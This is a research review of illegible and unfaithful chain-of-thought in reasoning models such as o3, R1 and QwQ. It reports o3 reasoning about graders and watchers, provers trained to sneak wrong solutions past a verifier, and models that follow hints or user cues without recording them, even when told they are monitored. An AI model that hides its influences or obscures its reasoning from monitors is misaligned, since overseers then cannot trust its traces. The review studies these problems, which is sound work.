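DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the usual stage of imitating human examples, because it thought human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning between two tags. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the original model having learned several languages.

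DeepSeek began training R1 with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to Marjanović and Patel, these included traces from R1-Zero that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. The reward made R1 slightly worse overall, with about the same results in mathematics and slightly lower ones in coding.

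1a3orn takes this drop in performance as evidence that natural drift isn't the whole explanation, since giving up a language that was no better shouldn't make the model worse. The evidence is fairly weak, because any second goal competes with the first, and even a pointless rule about wording might lower performance. 1a3orn also notes that the penalty would hurt a model that was merely copying a bilingual mathematician's notes. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether mixing languages counts as drift, because bilingual people do it constantly.

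Meta's experience with CWM, its open coding model, is closer to the stray word in the worked example. Meta reports, in a sentence Schoen quotes under 1a3orn's post, that gibberish usually lowers the reward and so becomes rarer early in training. It can increase later, when some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this especially on agentic software engineering tasks. These attempts are long, which leaves a lot of room for stray text, and each success rewards all of it. This shows that reinforcement learning can spread gibberish in models other than OpenAI's, but not how often this happens or whether the gibberish helped.

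In 2024, before releasing any reasoning models, OpenAI found a related problem in its work on prover-verifier games. When researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems, its written solutions became harder to check. They then trained it together with a smaller model that judged whether solutions were right, while a "sneaky" version of the solver tried to get wrong solutions accepted. The honest solutions became easier for people to check, but the model gained less accuracy than it could have. These solutions were written for readers, unlike a private trace, but the result suggests that there can be a trade-off between clarity and accuracy even on simple problems.

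### Does pressure to be brief create a new language?

Long traces cost money, so developers often reduce the reward for them. A model might plausibly respond by inventing a compressed language. 1a3orn tested this idea by giving the logic puzzles with animal names described earlier to DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty.

"Dg" takes more tokens than "Dog", other abbreviations such as "Ct" for "Cat" take the same number as the full word, and the passage that 1a3orn counted took slightly more tokens in shorthand than with the words spelled out. If the shorthand were a response to the penalty, it should save tokens. Together with the Chinese typing errors, this makes a good case that the model was imitating human notes.

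This doesn't completely rule out the length penalty as a cause. 1a3orn restored the missing letters in that passage but not the missing verbs, and leaving out a verb does save a token. The penalty may have pushed the model towards a terse style that it then copied from people, including the dropped letters, which save effort only when writing by hand.

Experiments on small models also give little support to the compression theory. One group took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces and gradually cut its token budget from 300–500 to 200 or fewer. Its responses shrank to about 180 tokens and its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text stayed mostly readable. The group never produced reasoning that was compressed, unreadable and still effective, though larger models might be better at this.

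Forcing a model to write more can produce nonsense. A researcher training a small Qwen model on prediction markets noticed its traces getting shorter and began penalising those that strayed too far from 1,000 tokens. The model then produced rambling sentences that barely made sense. Its traces looked normal with a target of about 600 tokens and more leeway, but became complete gibberish with a target of 1,600. The researcher had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that some odd text is padding.

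The 7-billion-parameter model's developers produced their most striking gibberish with a different method on a smaller model. They raised the sampling temperature during training, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and added a reward for varied output. Accuracy held steady or improved while nonsense accumulated between passages of clear reasoning. Several of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds. If the words were purely random, they should have differed between runs, so something in the starting model must have made these more likely.

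### o3 before and after safety training

The best evidence about o3 comes from comparing versions of it from different stages of training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* mainly covers what the model was thinking about. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about graders, monitors and rewards that aren't part of the task's story. During capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it wasn't being trained on such tests. Metagaming increased even in a test where the traces stayed about the same length, so longer traces don't explain the increase.

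This may help explain the change in words like "watchers" and "scoreboard". The model was writing more and more about something that the task never mentioned and that had no fixed name. It had to use some word for it, and nobody corrected its choice. If so, part of the semantic drift came from the new subject matter and would have happened even if the new words were no better than "grader".

Schoen attributes the repetitive loops to o3's safety training, in which OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning directly on the traces. He later obtained permission to release a few traces from before that training, and reported in a comment that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were dramatically rarer in them. This surprised him, because he had assumed the loops came from reinforcement learning. This claim does not appear in the study, and the public can check it against only a handful of traces.

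If Schoen is right, o3's loops are a poor example of the spandrel theory, though 1a3orn used them to illustrate it. Rewarding correct answers may have spread the individual words, but a later stage of imitation would have turned them into long repetitions. Schoen's account would also mean that supervised fine-tuning doesn't guarantee readable text in practice. Sullivan and Koller's bound on drift can be finite and still be large.

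Safety training changed the content of the traces unevenly as well. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in one that gives it a reason to underperform. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the first test or just stopped writing about it. Most of the published excerpts come from the finished o3, which had this safety training, so they are an unreliable guide to what outcome-based training does by itself.

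### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that if developers reward only correct answers and do nothing else about the trace, models will gradually change what their words mean. He isn't claiming that they will invent a new language or write "disclaim" fifty times in a row. He compares o3's earlier traces to the notes he types on his phone, which have evolved over time and which probably nobody else could read. He thinks there are probably easy ways to prevent the drift, but he doubts that companies will be disciplined enough to use them.

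1a3orn and nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who has read many traces, think o3 is an outlier. nostalgebraist thinks current models aren't under strong pressure to write either clearly or unclearly, and that how they write depends on details of the training and on the text they start from. 1a3orn emphasizes midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model may be trained on an older model's traces. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on traces from o3, that would explain why both write "marinade", and o3 and its successors would count as one piece of evidence rather than several.

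The main argument against the idea that reinforcement learning naturally makes traces unreadable is that many other models' traces are easier to read than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero, whose training included almost nothing to keep its traces readable, is clearer than o3, as far as nostalgebraist recalls. If unreadable traces were a natural result, other companies should have produced them by accident.

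Schoen answers that nobody outside those companies knows what they did to the traces. R1 is readable, but DeepSeek took several steps to make it so after R1-Zero turned out badly. Google or xAI may have done the same without saying so. He also objects to inventing a new explanation for each odd model. GPT-5 may have inherited its vocabulary from o3, but that wouldn't have led anyone to predict the sharp rise in non-Latin text in GPT-5.3-Codex.

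nostalgebraist's reply is the most damaging one in the exchange. If an unreadable model supports Schoen's theory, and a readable one only shows that its developer must have intervened, then no model could count against the theory. OpenAI did intervene in o3's traces during safety training, and by Schoen's own account they got worse. It's hard to assume that unknown interventions at every other company made traces better.

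1a3orn and Schoen disagree partly about what counts as drift. 1a3orn accepts that a model might use "watchers" for its graders, but says bored nine-year-olds could invent more of a language in five minutes. Schoen cares about smaller changes because a monitor has to interpret the words correctly. Both can be right, because a trace might be almost entirely English and still mislead a reader about the meaning of one important word.

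According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said that it used to train directly on its models' traces but stopped with the Claude 4.5 models, which still began by imitating traces from earlier models. Their traces stayed readable, which nostalgebraist took as a sign that starting with readable traces is enough to keep them readable. It later emerged that Anthropic had accidentally shown traces to the grader in some of the training episodes for several recent models. The grader had no instructions for handling the traces, but it could still have favoured ones that read well. A researcher quoted by Schoen now guesses that every Claude model has had significant training on its traces.

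So the Claude models don't show what happens without any pressure. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that illegible reasoning appeared during Mythos 5's training, despite the company's long record of readable models. That gives Schoen some support, but the problem was limited to a few training environments, so it looks more local than like a general drift away from English.

An experiment could test the two views against each other fairly directly. A developer would make two copies of one pretrained model and train one of them to imitate clean, readable traces. Both would then go through the same long course of outcome-based training on hard problems, with a reward that doesn't depend on wording and no grader that can see the trace. Readers who didn't know which copy or checkpoint they were looking at would judge what the words meant. If the copy with the clean start drifted anyway, and drifted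 further the longer it trained, Schoen would be right. If it stayed readable while the other one didn't, the starting data would be the deciding factor.

Sullivan and Koller partly address this by comparing training methods on the same model, and they find more drift when the task is new to the model. Their published example comes from a billion-parameter model solving grade-school maths, a setting very different from o3's. A large company could run the full comparison, which would be even more useful if both sides wrote down their predictions first.

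## Does the odd text do any of the reasoning?

Training can spread a word that contributes nothing or one that the model later comes to rely on. How "marinade" got into o3's traces therefore doesn't show whether o3 would get more questions wrong without it.

The model may need the content of the odd text to reach its answer. Or the text may help regardless of its content, either because each extra token gives the model another forward pass before it has to answer, or because the model's context usually includes such text and the model does worse when it is missing. A third possibility is that the model would do just as well without the text.

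Text can contribute to a model's reasoning even if its English meaning doesn't. Levy and colleagues distinguish the "reasoning text", which is the trace as a person reads it, from the "reasoning tokens", which are the same symbols as the model uses them. A word that makes no sense to a reader could still store a result that the model uses in a later step. Reading the trace can't rule this out, so researchers change the trace and check whether the model's answers change.

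### Jose's study of 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science questions, without the usual multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six Claude models. The others were DeepSeek-V3 (which DeepSeek trained further to make R1 and R1-Zero), Kimi K2, and two models trained to imitate R1. Jose cut the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters, and GPT-4o scored each chunk for illegibility, meaning how hard it was to follow.

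In one example, R1 has to work out how many organic products form when a brominated benzene reacts with sodium amide. Its trace begins in ordinary English and scores 1. A later passage, which scores 5, contains "benz Sibelius", presumably in place of "benzyne". Near the end, in a passage that scores 8, R1 writes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" and, after more unrelated words, answers 2.

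Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, but always returned to readable text for its answer. Traces were less readable towards the end and on harder questions. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose attributed the illegibility to the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

Jose then tested whether QwQ used the illegible text. If the model did all its useful reasoning in the readable part, it should be able to answer from that part alone. He cut each trace off where chunks began to score 6 or more, gave QwQ the text before that point as if it had just written it, and asked for an immediate answer. Wrong answers rose by 36%.

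In the abstract of his paper, Jose gives the loss as 53% of the model's accuracy, which could be the same result expressed differently. If a model drops from 40% right to 19% right, its accuracy falls by just over half, while its wrong answers rise from 60% to 81%, an increase of about a third. This arithmetic is only approximate because Jose's grading allowed partly correct answers.

QwQ lost half its accuracy, which suggests that it needed something in the part Jose removed. But QwQ didn't do better when it wrote less readably. Jose sampled 100 attempts at each question and compared the readability of each trace with whether the answer was right. The more readable attempts did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (r = 0.061), which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The differences between questions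 may not mean much either, because with 100 attempts each, chance alone would typically shift a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction.

Jose concludes that QwQ probably hasn't found an efficient code or a way of reasoning in alien concepts, since either should work better than plain English. This is reasonable, but a modest benefit might not show up in the correlation. Attempts that go badly may run longer, and longer traces are less readable. If so, illegible attempts should do worse than average even when the odd text does nothing, and a benefit from the text could offset that.

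### What happened on a different host

Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. nostalgebraist had read many of R1's traces, found even the long ones fluent, and suspected that Jose's host had set the model up incorrectly. Badly configured copies of R1 lapse into what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a mixture of unrelated words that look almost randomly chosen.

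In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same 100 questions, three attempts at each, and the same judge. Only the host changed, from Targon to Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
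| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new traces scored above 5. Three scored 5, and the problems the judge noted in them were difficult chemical notation, repetition and convoluted explanations, which are very different from odd phrases like "benz Sibelius".

With about 300 answers from each host, the drop in wrong answers is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The increase in fully correct answers is much smaller and could be luck. The hosts differed particularly on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more. On those questions, Targon's R1 was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Both companies apparently served a version of R1 with its weights rounded to 8 bits, so the rounding doesn't explain the difference.

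This is good evidence that R1's gibberish was useless or harmful, and that it came mostly from the host. A host fault could also explain why Jose found that traces get worse towards the end and on harder questions. If the fault occasionally inserts a wrong token, the model has to continue from the error, and errors can accumulate. Harder questions would then be affected more if they need longer traces. This explanation fits less well with the fact that the models in Jose's study returned to coherent text when they answered, whereas nostalgebraist had seen token soup in R1's answers as well as its traces.

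Jose found the rerun convincing. He wrote that his paper doesn't support some of its claims with good evidence, and that he should have compared the hosts' accuracy before deciding which were running R1 properly. In retrospect, he would have published a "mildly interesting blogpost" about some of the results.

He still thinks the truncation test and the correlation are interesting. Both used QwQ, which he believes depends less on the host, though he isn't confident. He also points out that odd text could be better for a model than stopping early, even if readable reasoning would have been better still. nostalgebraist accepts this distinction and claims only that the gibberish was worse than readable reasoning, but suspects, without having tested it, that the gibberish was also no better than stopping early.

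### Judges disagree about what is illegible

The QwQ results also depend on the judge, because its illegibility scores determined where Jose cut each trace. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), which was meant to extend Jose's work, reports further trouble reproducing the behaviour in open models. It also reports that different judge models gave inconsistent scores, and that some high scores may have been caused by Chinese words that made sense in context. Others had told Jose that his judge scored readable but hard-to-follow reasoning too high.

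Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Jose wanted to find meaningless text, so a coherent passage in Chinese should have scored as perfectly legible, but Emmons and colleagues would give it a 0. Emmons and colleagues also grade only traces from tasks that the model solves. That rule would have excluded 42 of the 60 most illegible traces in Jose's R1 data, because they ended in wrong answers.

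A judge may still be good enough to pick out traces for a person to read. Using one to decide which sentences to remove from a model's reasoning is much riskier, because each mistake removes reasoning the model may need.

### What else truncation removes

Even with a perfect judge, Jose's truncation test couldn't show that the illegible text was useful. Suppose QwQ makes a mistake, writes a line of nonsense, returns to plain English and corrects the mistake. Cutting the trace at the nonsense also removes the correction, so the answer gets worse even if the nonsense did nothing. A commenter on Jose's post raised this problem. Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results, but smaller chunks only locate the cut more precisely, and the test still removes everything after it.

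Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, examined a closely related problem in readable traces. They studied 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs as it worked on ten difficult maths questions. In one test they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, as Jose did. By this measure, the sentences that performed calculations mattered most.

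Interrupting the model to force an answer can understate the importance of a sentence that leads to useful reasoning later. In one of the researchers' questions, the model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits, each worth four binary digits, make 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model now writes "let me check this by converting to decimal". If the researchers interrupt it there, it may still answer 20, and the sentence will look unimportant. Without the interruption, it would have worked out that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore needs 19 binary digits. The measure would attribute the correction entirely to the calculation, even though the model only did the calculation because it had decided to check.

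Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence T in its place. They counted only replacements that differed enough in meaning, and compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) )

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers when the model keeps S, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution when it writes something different. The divergence is zero if replacing S does not change the distribution of answers. Planning sentences and expressions of doubt, such as those that lead the model to backtrack, now scored higher than calculations.

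In this model, changing the meaning of readable sentences about what to do next changed the answers, so those sentences do some of the reasoning. Extra computation or habit wouldn't explain that effect. Two other measures, based on which earlier sentences the model attends to, correlated only weakly with this one (about 0.2). Resampling could be applied to illegible sentences too, although it is hard to replace nonsense with something that has a "different meaning".

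*What counts as illegible reasoning?* was going to include a similar experiment with QwQ, but it reports a simpler one, which gave the model complete traces and measured how often it then answered correctly. The less readable traces led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length. Longer traces may have contained more useful reasoning or allowed more computation. Either way, the result does not support the idea that the illegible passages themselves were useful.

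Truncation also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. QwQ normally finishes a trace before it answers, but Jose made it answer from traces that could stop mid-sentence. Smaller changes can also hurt performance. A Claude model's accuracy on maths problems fell by 7% when researchers at Anthropic asked it to divide its thoughts into blocks without changing the wording. Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the idea of vestigial reasoning, gives another example in a comment on Jose's post. A model that judged loan applications was right 99.5% of the time with its usual trace and 81.3% when it had to answer immediately. Biddulph thinks the trace contained no useful reasoning and that the missing text simply confused the model.

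### Deleting the text and retraining

A fairer test would let the model get used to the missing text. Biddulph suggests sampling traces and answers from a model, deleting the illegible tokens, and fine-tuning the model on the edited traces together with the original answers. In another version, dots replace the deleted tokens, in case the model was using them only for extra computation. Together with a plain deletion test, the two versions would distinguish most of the possibilities:

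| If the odd text is... | Delete it without retraining | Delete it and retrain | Replace it with dots and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| load-bearing | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| extra computation | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy holds |
| a habit | accuracy falls | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |
| useless | accuracy holds | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |

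The experiment would need at least two comparison models. One would train on the unedited traces, because fine-tuning can change accuracy by itself. The other would train on traces with the same number of ordinary words deleted at random, to measure how much gaps alone reduce accuracy. Because a model might learn a new way to reach the answer during retraining, high accuracy would show that the odd text is unnecessary, but not that the original model never used it.

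Fabien Roger, who ran an earlier experiment of this kind at Anthropic, was 90% confident that deleting the illegible text from the traces of Jose's models and retraining would reduce performance by no more than 3%. He guessed that careful editing could bring the loss below 1%. Jose expected a loss of more than 3% for models whose traces were at least as illegible as o3's, though a smaller one than his truncation test had found. Jose had wanted to run the experiment but never got around to it.

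They differ partly over whether an editor could choose the right words to delete. One of Jose's examples reads "gem jer eats SAND the protonation-bids, leading possibly to three product calculation". The answer to the question the model was working on was three, so at least one of these words may matter. Jose asked a Claude model to explain the passage, but its response expressed only confusion. If an editor deleted the whole sentence and accuracy fell, that wouldn't show that "SAND" had affected the answer.

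### Rewording readable traces

Roger's own experiment used traces that looked normal. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tested whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hiding reasoning in its wording or formatting, for example by choosing a numbered list over a bulleted one. Rewording the trace should destroy most such codes while keeping the meaning.

Roger took 10,000 traces that led to correct answers on maths problems and had another Claude model reword them. He trained one copy of the base model on the reworded traces and another on the originals. The two copies scored very nearly the same on MATH, a set of competition problems. If the original wording had contained much extra reasoning, the copy trained on the reworded traces should have done worse.

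Rewording might not have broken every code, but Roger was sure it would have destroyed at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the answer. If so, hidden codes could have contributed at most about 7 percentage points, five times the gap between the two copies, while the trace as a whole contributed more than 50.

Another copy learned to leave the trace empty, and a further one learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did badly. The counting copy had thousands of extra forward passes, so extra computation alone couldn't replace the reasoning. Together with the rewording result, this supports the view that Claude's maths answers depend on the ordinary content of its traces.

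The rewording result is weak evidence about o3's odd words, because these traces didn't contain any. Rewording would also be a poor test of them. An editor can reword "let's check the other side", but would have to guess what "disclaim disclaim illusions" means and might add an idea that wasn't in the original. Deleting the odd words avoids this guesswork, but the gaps can also hurt performance. When Roger randomly removed 5% of the words from traces and trained a smaller model on the result, performance fell slightly, and removing 20% hurt it much more. A loss of 3% after deleting odd words could therefore come from the gaps, which is why the comparison with random deletions matters.

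*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from reasoning traces for simple tasks, such as multiplying two five-digit numbers, with little effect on performance. Storing each intermediate number in a single special token also worked. This beat the original traces on five-digit multiplication but did worse on problems with larger numbers to store. For this kind of task, the model needs the intermediate results, but the sentences around them are mostly unnecessary. Terse or odd-looking notes could therefore work as well as full sentences, provided that they keep the results.

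### Training on the wrong traces

In some tasks, even the intermediate results seem unnecessary. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each step in a trace gives a square's coordinates, its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance from the goal. The researchers wrote a program to check these traces mechanically, which can't be done with traces in English.

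They then shuffled the traces, so that each maze kept its correct solution but was paired with a search through a different maze. On mazes of the kind used in training, a model trained only on solutions solved 10.0%. Adding the correct traces to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding the shuffled ones instead raised it to 83.3%. The gap was much larger when models were trained on a different set of mazes, which could contain loops, and tested on an unfamiliar, cave-like type. Models trained on correct traces solved 62.1% of these, while models trained on shuffled traces solved 95.4%.

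A search through the wrong maze can't record progress through the right one, at least not in the way A* would, so the shuffled traces must have helped in some other way, most obviously by giving the model more computation before it answered. Their regular format also seems to matter. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the traces was shuffled, and recovered as the share approached 100%. One explanation is that a model trained mostly on correct traces learns to rely on them and makes mistakes when they are wrong, while a model trained only on irrelevant traces learns to ignore what they describe.

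Reinforcement learning made the models better at solving mazes but did not make their traces more accurate overall. The model trained on shuffled traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% accuracy, yet none of its correct solutions had a valid trace. In one model trained on correct traces, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

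The maze results are the best evidence here that irrelevant text can help a model. But a single illegal step makes a trace fail the validity check, so an invalid trace may still record most of a sensible search. On familiar mazes, the model trained on correct traces produced a fully valid trace for 97.7% of its correct solutions, so validity and correctness were closely connected there. The check also uses only the tokens' meanings in A*. Reinforcement learning rewards any choice of tokens that helps, so the model could in principle have learned its own use for the irrelevant squares, as Levy and colleagues' distinction allows.

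It is also hard to generalise from the maze models to o3, because they had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and only one type of problem to learn. Valmeekam and colleagues do report largely similar results after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model on the mazes. But irrelevant tokens don't help with everything, since Claude did badly at maths when it counted to 3,000. The researchers claim only that traces don't need to have a meaning people can interpret, and accept that some traces do.

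### Does o3 ignore its own odd words?

The public can't edit o3's raw traces, but anyone can put the odd words common in them into a prompt. One user asked o3 to invent a sudoku puzzle and scattered "marinade", "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" through the request. o3 made the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user replaced them with "glitch", "quantum", "syntax" and other words, o3 commented that the phrase seemed to be a stylistic choice. The user tentatively suggested that o3's odd words work like padding, shifting its activations in some simple direction without meaning anything.

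If so, the odd words would serve at most as habit or extra computation. But the result may not be reliable. When a second user tried the same "glitch" prompt, o3's only reaction was to call for fewer starting digits for "a more glitchy feel". A glitch theme suits a sudoku better than a marinade theme does, which might explain why o3 used the glitch theme and ignored the marinade one. Users also see only summaries of o3's reasoning, which may have left out a reaction to the odd words. A model may also ignore a word in a user's message but still make use of it in its own trace.

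The first user later found evidence against the padding theory in the traces that OpenAI and Apollo had published. Of the 114 uses of "marinade" in those traces, 100 are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade" in a single test, which gives the model a reason to underperform. Padding should be spread more evenly. A researcher who worked on that study also doubts that the words are always meaningless. Like 1a3orn, he suspects that some of them began as by-products of training and later became useful, with meanings that vary by context and don't quite match ordinary English.

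However, a word can fit its context without being necessary. People say "well" and "you know" at predictable points in a conversation, and could usually leave them out. Given how o3 uses "watchers", the word probably carries meaning, but o3 might get just as many answers right without it.

### What this implies for different kinds of odd text

Shorthand such as DeepSeek V3.2's "Dg" for "Dog" is probably an ordinary part of the reasoning. The model has to keep track of which animal came first, and it can do that with short names as well as full ones. R1's jumbled text is the opposite case. It largely disappeared when the host changed, and the model made fewer mistakes without it.

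It is harder to tell whether the illegible text helped QwQ. Something after Jose's cut helped the model, but it could have been readable reasoning between the illegible passages, or the chance to finish its trace in the usual way. QwQ is an open model, so anyone with enough computing power could test this by deleting the illegible text and retraining the model.

Only OpenAI could run that experiment on o3, because it requires the model's weights and many raw traces. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b might have served as a substitute, but the OpenAI and Apollo researchers looked for o3's vocabulary in its traces and didn't find it.

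## Does a readable trace show how the model reached its answer?

A trace can be in clear English and still give a wrong account of the model's reasoning. The model may have chosen its answer before it wrote any reasons. It may have relied on something it left out of the trace, such as a remark by the user. Or it may describe a method it didn't use. When a Claude model explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school, but its activations followed a different one.

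Unmentioned influences are relatively easy to study, because researchers can add one themselves and see whether the answer changes.

### The hint experiment

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
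4. Count how many traces in those cases mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before there were reasoning models. In some of their prompts, the position of the correct option in the worked examples followed a pattern, which affected the models' answers but wasn't mentioned in the traces. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this rules out the simple picture in which the question shapes the trace and the trace alone decides the answer. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes. According to the summary of this work in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the answer depended heavily on the trace in some tasks and much less in others.

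Anthropic ran the hint experiment on reasoning models in 2025. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

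Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its trace and so mention more of what influenced it. The rate of such mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to pick these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of traces. The traces often contained long arguments for the wrong answer.

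These percentages may be too low, because a model that is unsure of its answer may change it regardless of the hint. If the hint points to an option the model didn't choose at first, a model that ignores the hint and guesses among four options will still pick the hinted one a quarter of the time. The experiment counts its trace as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint didn't influence the answer. Anthropic tried to correct for guessing, but METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests that the correction may not always work.

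### Results from 2026

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned 39.7% of the hints it followed, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

The measured rate at which a model acknowledges hints depends a lot on the classification method and the kind of hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also cites a study in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The difference between the 89.9% and R1's 39% therefore may not mean that DeepSeek's models have become more open.

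Models that work as agents often pick up cues from emails, documents or search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with such cues, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees after seeing signs of the user's politics. The signs came either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as a browsing history.

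A trace passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference; mentioning the preference wasn't enough. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool result than through a user message, and less often when they had to infer it. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close that gap.

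Gema and colleagues also calculate how often an answer follows the preference without a recorded decision:

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

If 50% of answers match the cue and 40% of those traces record the decision, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers match the cue without a record of the decision. Some of that 30% may not be hidden influence, because each scenario appears with cues for both sides of an issue, and a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would match it about half the time. Answers matched the cue 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. The researchers kept only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. If cues from tools have less effect on the answer, part of the gap could come from traces where there was no influence to record.

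### Answers that come before the reasons

To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace: using a probe, interrupting the model and making it choose, and asking another model which answer the text had indicated so far.

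On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text-reading model could identify the answer. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The mismatch between how fast the probe and the text-reading model improved was 0.417 for R1 on the easy questions and only 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

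Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the expected answer. This suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty, although they did not consistently occur at the same moment as the change.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence that settles the answer. They stopped each trace after every sentence, made the model answer and recorded its confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence that increased this confidence the most. A Gemma 4 model typically reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Much of the text after the boundary looked like careful rechecking but barely affected the answer.

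The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. When they altered half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it, so the later text still had some effect on the answer.

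Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without influencing it. I think this undervalues the steps that check the answer. If a check had overturned the answer, the largest jump in confidence would probably have come after it, which would have put the boundary after it too. The checks among the later steps are therefore mostly ones that found nothing wrong. These can still be real checks, just as adding up a bill a second time is a real check even when the total is the same.

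Experiments that change the decision itself give stronger evidence that models can make up reasons afterwards. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could often predict, before a model had written any of its trace, whether it would call a tool. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, a technique called steering. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace. Steering caused the change, so the reasons in the trace can't fully explain it.

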